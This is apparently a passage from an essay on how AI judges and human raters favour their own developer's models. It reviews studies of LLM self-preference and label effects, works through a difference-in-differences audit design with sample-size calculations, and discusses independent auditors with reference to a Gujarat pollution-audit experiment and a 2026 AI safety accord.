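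Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found large label effects and almost no self-preference. Four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on social and political topics, under ten descriptions of the source. Telling the models "you wrote this" slightly lowered agreement for three of the four. Attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered it for all four. The fall was largest for the Chinese model DeepSeek, at 6 points overall and 24 points on international relations. DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle.

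A small pilot, *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026), adds little. It compared scores with and without model names on 58 questions, and reports that names mattered more on political questions than on factual ones. Three of the 36 comparisons in its two main tables are statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about two.

The strongest evidence that AI judges respond to ownership itself comes from Chae and colleagues, whose labels named no model. They also removed writing style from the task by having ten models each pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, 30 times. The same models then scored the selections on a 7-point scale. Without labels, self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With labels, selections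 described as "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 and those described as the choice of "another language model" averaged 4.5, regardless of which model had made them.

This is the reverse of the medical result, where judges had a large blind bias and names added nothing. Several differences between the studies could explain it:

- The medical answers were full texts with a recognisable style. The story selections contained only prewritten sentences, so there was no familiar wording to prefer.
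- "Your own selection" tells a judge directly that the item is its own, while a model name does so only if the judge knows its name.
- Twenty stock sentences give a judge little to go on, so it may lean more heavily on the label.
- The medical judges compared eight answers side by side, while the story judges scored one selection at a time.

No study has varied these one by one. Together, the two results suggest that the bias in blind tests comes largely from how a text is written, and that AI judges can also favour their own work when they are told explicitly that it is theirs.

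Chen and colleagues tested the effect of style more directly by having another model rewrite both sides' answers in the same style. One small Llama model's bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The remaining bias may come from content that the rewriting did not change.

### When the judge's own answer really is better

Comparing judges with one another can't establish which is right. Ansari and colleagues had not finished having doctors grade the answers, so it's possible that some judges ranked their own answers higher because they detected merits that the others missed. It would be odd, though, if all eight detected extra merits in their own work more often than extra faults. A more likely problem is that models miss their own errors when judging. For example, a model that has learned a wrong dose may give it in an answer and then approve it as a judge.

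Researchers can look for such errors with a reference standard, which is clearest for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used such tasks and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more often, largely because those answers were more often correct. When their answers were wrong, however, stronger models were also more likely to prefer them anyway.

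A judge that chooses its own wrong answer may not be showing favouritism either. If it can't solve a problem, it will also struggle to grade it, and may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and comparing how likely the judge was to choose each. On a reading test, one Llama model gave its own wrong answers an average 35.3% chance of beating a better answer, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. A small Qwen model gave its own wrong answers a 30.0% chance, 6.5 points less than it gave other models'.

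Across repetitions of four earlier studies, uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Many of the judges were small models that are now well out of date, so the percentage may not hold for current ones, but the control for uncertainty would work equally well with people.

Because open-ended questions have no answer key, Chen and colleagues used the majority verdict of three outside models as a "gold judgment" and subtracted it from the judge's own verdict. In one comparison, a Qwen model preferred its own answers to a Llama model's 52.3% of the time, but the gold judgment preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so the judge had underrated itself by 2.2 points. The gold judgment agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test items. If the three outside models share the judge's biases, the subtraction removes some of the bias along with the effect of answer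 quality.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores instead. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained annotators scored each answer, and the same nine models judged them. The main equation, slightly simplified, was

judge's score = a + δ + β·H + γ·O + λ·F,

where H is the average human score, O is 1 for the judge's own answer, and F is 1 for an answer by another model in its family. The constant δ captures how generous the judge is, and β how closely it follows the human scores. That leaves γ as self-preference and λ as family preference. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured their relatives. Llama 3 8B marked itself down.

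Noise in the human scores could produce part of this pattern, as noisy blind scores could in the conference experiment. If the annotators' scores understate how much better a strong model's answers are, a fair judge will seem to favour itself when it is strong and mark itself down when it is weak. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest of the nine models, and Llama 3 8B was one of the two weakest. But noise doesn't explain the family preference well, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet also raised the scores of its weaker predecessors. The two strong models' self-preference also remained when Spiliopoulou and colleagues left out the weakest models, and when they replaced the human scores with scores from other families' judges.

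The equation also treats the annotators as unbiased. That assumption is reasonable for measuring AI judges from other companies, but circular for a developer checking its own raters. Awuni and colleagues avoided relying entirely on people or on models by comparing AI judges with one another, then adding human verdicts as a further control. The family preference barely changed when they did so. Their human verdicts were also noisy: the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 items.

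### From AI judges to people

The method also applies to human raters with few changes, and blind grading can leave a large bias in place with them too.

The size of the bias in AI judges does not carry over to human raters. An AI judge grading its own answer wrote it, while an in-house rater has usually only read guidelines and graded earlier outputs. An AI judge grading a sister model is a better comparison, but even those two models probably share far more training than a rater and a model do. People may also like familiar phrasing, though nobody has measured how much this affects raters' grades. Recognition will probably matter less for human raters than for AI judges, since even the Carnegie Mellon researchers often failed to tell two models apart.

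The medical study's finding of almost no name effect is even less transferable to employees, because they know who pays them, as the forensic experts in Murrie and Boccaccini's experiment did. No AI judge in these studies had a comparable incentive.

AI judges are not always independent of human raters. A developer can train an AI judge on its raters' grades, and the judge may then learn the raters' preferences, including any bias towards the developer's own model. If the judge and the raters both rate that model higher, their agreement is weak evidence that the raters are impartial.

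## How would an audit of a developer's raters be built, and how large must it be?

To find out whether a developer's raters favour its models, an auditor could have in-house and outside raters compare the same pairs of answers, one from the developer's model and one from a rival's. Raters would sometimes see the developers' names and sometimes not, and the auditor would count how often they choose the answer from the developer's model. To learn whether raters are marking one model up or the other down, the auditor would also need a separate score for each answer.

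### The procedure

1. The auditor draws a few thousand requests at random from those that users really make, and has both models answer each one. If an answer names its own model, the auditor drops the pair and reports how many pairs this removed.
2. The auditor picks in-house raters by lot from the developer's full list. It recruits outside raters with similar education and asks about their past projects, in case one of them has worked for the developer without knowing it.
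3. Each rater compares 100 pairs without names. A lottery decides which pairs these are and which answer appears on the left.
4. Each rater then guesses the origin of the answers in some new unlabelled pairs, which are equally good by a reference standard.
5. Each rater compares another 100 pairs, this time with the true names.
6. For some of the pairs, specialists or automatic tests establish which answer is better.

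Steps 3 to 5 have to run in order. The blind comparisons and the guesses come before the labelled pairs because a rater who had already seen 100 labelled pairs would know more about each model's style. The guesses follow the blind comparisons so that they can't influence the blind choices.

The drawback is that everyone sees the names last, when they are more practised and more tired. Outside raters follow the same schedule, so the difference-in-differences removes any drift shared by both groups. To check that the drift is the same, the auditor can give a randomly chosen tenth of the raters in each group a second batch without names.

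Raters work alone, and each has a permanent code so that the auditor can trace all of that rater's choices. Some raters may look up an origin that was hidden from them or ignore a label they were shown. The auditor should still count their choices under the condition the lottery assigned, as Feld and his colleagues did with students who wrote their names on exams against instructions.

### What each comparison identifies

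Here are some invented results, showing how often each group chose the own model's answer:

| | Names hidden | Names shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house raters | 55% | 58% | +3 |
| Outside raters | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Difference | 5 | 8 | 3 |

In the guessing task, both groups identified the origin correctly 70% of the time and wrongly 30%, so k, the share of the label effect that remains in blind grading, is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

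The outside raters' row shows how names affect people who have no tie to either developer. If they had also moved towards the own model when they saw its name, its reputation would be a likely reason, and the auditor would subtract that movement from the in-house raters' 3 points. Here there is nothing to subtract. Correcting the 3 points for the leak gives the in-house label effect:

L = 3 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 5 points.

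The 5-point difference in blind grading consists of shared taste and the part of the label effect that leaked, so

T = 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 3 points.

Together they make up the 8-point difference when names are shown.

An auditor who assumed that hiding the names had worked perfectly would swap these two numbers, attributing 3 points to the label and 5 to shared taste. The developer might then conclude that its raters' training was the main problem and hire different people, even though better concealment would remove more of the bias.

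The split depends heavily on k. With k at 0.2, the label effect would be 3.75 points and shared taste 4.25. With k at 0.6, they would be 7.5 and 0.5. The total of 8 points doesn't depend on k, so the auditor should report it first and give the split as a range.

Here, "shared taste" also includes any liking for the company's models that raters had before they joined, and any greater skill at spotting errors.

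### How many comparisons

The simplest calculation treats every choice as independent, as though a different person had made each one. A percentage near 50% that is based on n choices has a standard error of 0.5 ÷ √n. The difference-in-differences combines four such percentages, so its standard error is

√(4 × 0.25 ÷ n) = 1 ÷ √n,

where n is the number of choices in each of the four cells. Researchers usually want an 80% chance that a real effect will pass a 5% significance test. That requires the effect to be 2.8 times its standard error, of which 1.96 is the test's threshold and 0.84 is a margin for bad luck. For a difference-in-differences of d,

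n = (2.8 ÷ d)².

Detecting a 5-point difference-in-differences (d = 0.05) takes about 3,100 choices per cell, and detecting a 3-point one takes about 8,700. In the example, the label effect is 5 points, but leaks in the blinding reduce the observed effect to 3. The audit therefore needs almost 35,000 choices in total, nearly three times as many as it would with perfect blinding.

Some of the other quantities need far fewer choices:

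| Quantity | Observed size | Choices per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the groups, names shown | 8 points | 600 |
| Difference between the groups, names hidden | 5 points | 1,600 |
| Label effect, before correction for leaks | 3 points | 8,700 |
| Shared taste, after correction for leaks | 3 points | 14,000 |

The first two rows use only two of the four cells. Estimating shared taste takes the most choices because the estimate contains the errors of both the blind difference and the label effect. An audit therefore needs fairly few choices to establish that in-house raters choose their own developer's model more often than outsiders do, but many more to work out why.

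Studies of AI judges can be much smaller when the effects are large. A power analysis in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that about 114 comparisons would give a 90% chance of detecting a judge that preferred its own answer 65% of the time instead of 50%. A 15-point effect needs a twenty-fifth as many observations as a 3-point one, and the test estimates one percentage instead of four. However, the test doesn't distinguish a judge's bias towards its own answers from a difference in their quality.

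### Why a few busy raters aren't enough

In practice, each rater makes many choices, and these are not independent. A rater who likes long answers will keep choosing them, so if the developer's own model writes long answers, all of that rater's choices will lean towards it.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how ignoring this changes the number of ratings a study appears to need. They repeatedly drew simulated studies from real collections of human ratings and checked how many ratings were needed to tell a good model from a deliberately degraded one. In one collection, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. There, 500 ratings were enough on most of their eight measures when the researchers ignored who had rated what, but five of the measures needed 2,500 when they kept each batch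 and its raters together. They add that this correction is impossible for many ordinary evaluations, which often don't record which ratings came from the same person.

The effect on an audit can be worked out. Let s be the standard deviation of raters' true preferences for the own model, R the number of raters in each cell and m the number of choices each one makes. If every rater worked in only one cell, the squared standard error of the difference-in-differences would be about

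(4 ÷ R) × (s² + 0.25 ÷ m).

Adding raters reduces both terms in the brackets, while having each rater make more choices reduces only the second. If s is 10 points, an audit with 20 raters per cell has a standard error of at least 4.5 points, however many pairs they compare, so it could reliably detect only a bias of 12.5 points or more. OpenAI had about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, just enough for two such cells.

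To detect a 3-point difference-in-differences, the auditor would need about 440 raters per cell if each made 100 choices, and still about 360 if each made 1,000.

This is why every rater works both with and without names. A rater's general preference for the developer's model then appears in both batches and cancels out, leaving only the differences in how strongly names affect each rater. If those differences have a standard deviation of 5 points and each batch has 100 choices, about 130 in-house and 130 outside raters are enough, a total of 260 instead of almost 1,800. The standard error would be 1.07 points. Doubling the choices per rater would reduce it to 0.88, and doubling the number of raters would reduce it to 0.76.

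The reduction in sample size doesn't apply to shared taste, because nobody can be both an in-house and an outside rater. Detecting a 3-point effect of shared taste would take about 315 people in each group, but about 30 in each could detect the full 8-point difference with names shown. A sensible auditor would start with the smaller study and run the larger one only if the smaller one found a difference.

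The values of s and the other standard deviation are guesses, and the auditor would have to estimate them in a pilot. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, a methods paper in psychology, confirms that adding people increases power more than adding trials does. The paper makes an exception for effects that run in the same direction for everyone. A small average effect then implies that people differ little, so a researcher can use fewer people with more trials each. A shared direction is plausible for many effects in cognitive psychology but risky to assume here, because some employees may overcompensate and mark their own company's model down.

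Studies that only rank models can use fewer raters. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which had people compare synthetic voices in Indian languages, found that the ranking became stable with 100 to 200 raters. The researchers warn that small differences between neighbouring systems were still uncertain with that many raters, so an audit of the same size may not detect a bias of a few points.

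The auditor also needs many different requests. If 260 raters all compared the same 30 pairs, the result would be precise for those pairs but would be little guide to others. With 130 raters per group, each cell contains 13,000 choices, enough to cover 2,600 pairs five times each.

The whole audit would need 52,000 comparisons. At five minutes each, they would take about 4,300 hours, which a large developer could easily pay for. But OpenAI's experts spent over an hour on the average comparison for *GDPval*, and at that rate the work would take one person 26 years. With only 2,000 hours for such tasks, the auditor could collect just 500 choices per cell and would probably miss any difference-in-differences below 12.5 points, even if every choice were independent.

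### Objections

Raters who know that someone is checking them for favouritism may suppress it. Comparing them with outside raters would remove this effect only if both groups reacted equally, and in-house raters have more reason to hide favouritism. A finding of favouritism is therefore more trustworthy than a finding of none. The auditor can reduce the problem by mixing audit pairs into the ordinary queue, after raters have agreed in general terms to occasional checks. This works less well if raters do not normally see developers' names, because the names would reveal the audit.

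Raters or their managers may also refuse to take part. At Maastricht, Feld and colleagues lost seven of 34 eligible courses because the coordinators declined permission or never replied. An auditor should report any refusals, because the teams that decline could be the most biased.

Another objection is that outside raters have their own tastes. These tastes distort the estimate of shared taste but not the label effect, because they are the same whether or not raters see names. The auditor can recruit several outside groups, such as people who rarely use chatbots and regular users of the rival's model, and report the estimate against each. If the estimate barely changes between groups, the choice of outsiders probably doesn't matter much. Each additional group requires hundreds more people.

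In-house raters may also choose their own model more often because they are better at the job. Imagine a set of programming tasks where exactly one answer in each pair works, and it is the own model's answer in 75% of the pairs. The table shows how often blind raters choose that model's answer, with one row for outside raters and two possibilities for in-house raters:

| Raters | Own model's answer works | Rival's answer works | All pairs |
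|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 75% | 25% | 62.5% |
| In-house, more skilled | 85% | 15% | 67.5% |
| In-house, biased | 80% | 30% | 67.5% |

The skilled and the biased raters both choose the developer's model 5 points more often than outsiders do. But on pairs where only the rival's answer works, skilled raters choose the developer's broken answer less often than outsiders do, and biased raters choose it more often. The auditor can see this difference only by using the reference standard from step 6. If choices were independent, telling a rate of 25% from one of 30% would take about 1,250 choices from each group on such pairs. The auditor can include extra pairs of this kind, because the test doesn't depend on how common they are.

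The test works only where someone can establish the right answer. For a condolence letter or a joke, the auditor can't tell whether in-house raters have better judgment or just different tastes.

The last objection is that false labels would deceive the developer's staff, although they would let the auditor compare ratings under correct and swapped names. The procedure above doesn't use them. Hiding a name withholds information but doesn't tell raters anything false, and the Maastricht researchers obtained formal approval from the school's Board of Examiners even for that.

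Avoiding deception requires a much larger sample. If true names add 5 points to the own model's share and swapped names subtract 5, the auditor observes a 10-point difference instead of a 3-point one, and needs about 800 independent choices per cell instead of 8,700. Even if raters recognised four in ten of the false labels and responded to the true origin, the difference would be 6 points, which needs about 2,200. An auditor could reasonably use false labels in a small study of contractors who have agreed that some information may be wrong. For permanent staff, who may distrust every label afterwards, the larger study without false labels seems preferable.

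### Who should run it

A developer that audits its own raters has an interest in finding no bias. Hiring an outside firm doesn't necessarily solve this, because the firm may want to be hired again.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to submit a yearly pollution audit from a private firm that they chose and paid. Existing safeguards required audit teams to renew their certification every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm could also lose its licence for inaccurate reports. Yet plants often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the pollution readings, which suggests that auditors hadn't taken some of them.

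The researchers worked with the state regulator and all 473 eligible plants in two regions. Half of the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. A technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits.
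4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the agency's.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as meeting the pollution standard. The new rules reduced such false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully for the plants under the new rules, so the new rules changed how auditors behaved and didn't just replace bad firms with good ones. Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution.

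Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so their experiment can't show which of them mattered, though they have some non-experimental evidence that pay for accuracy helped. The package could be adapted to AI raters. A regulator or an industry body would assign the auditor and pay it from a fund that all developers contribute to, and a second organisation would repeat part of the auditor's work.

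That last part is harder to transfer, because a second group of raters may disagree with the first for legitimate reasons, whereas a second visit to a chimney measures nearly the same pollution. The second organisation could instead recalculate the results from the raw choices, check that the lotteries were fair, and repeat the comparisons that have a reference standard.

Leading American developers have recently promised to hire outside auditors, though to assess safety controls rather than raters' bias. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The accord calls for internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment, a team to check those controls, an external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and oversight by a board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six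 AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that in December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month "to monitor model safety".

None of these commitments mentions the people who grade outputs, but an auditor might still examine those graders if a safety control relied on their grades. For example, Anthropic used internal panels to score how much its models could help someone make weapons, and an auditor could reasonably ask whether those panels were impartial. The auditor would probably leave out published comparisons with a rival's model and the preference data used in training, because they are further from the accord's purpose.

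The accord also resembles the old system in Gujarat, since each company hires its own auditor. Avani Desai, who heads the audit firm Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, *Schellman CEO*, 2026). Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the Gujarat results support her concern. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline.

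The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They could use those meetings to require any developer that publishes a comparison with a rival to have outside raters grade a sample of the same outputs, and to report the results from both its own raters and the outside raters. About 30 raters in each group would be enough to detect a difference as large as the 8 points in the example.
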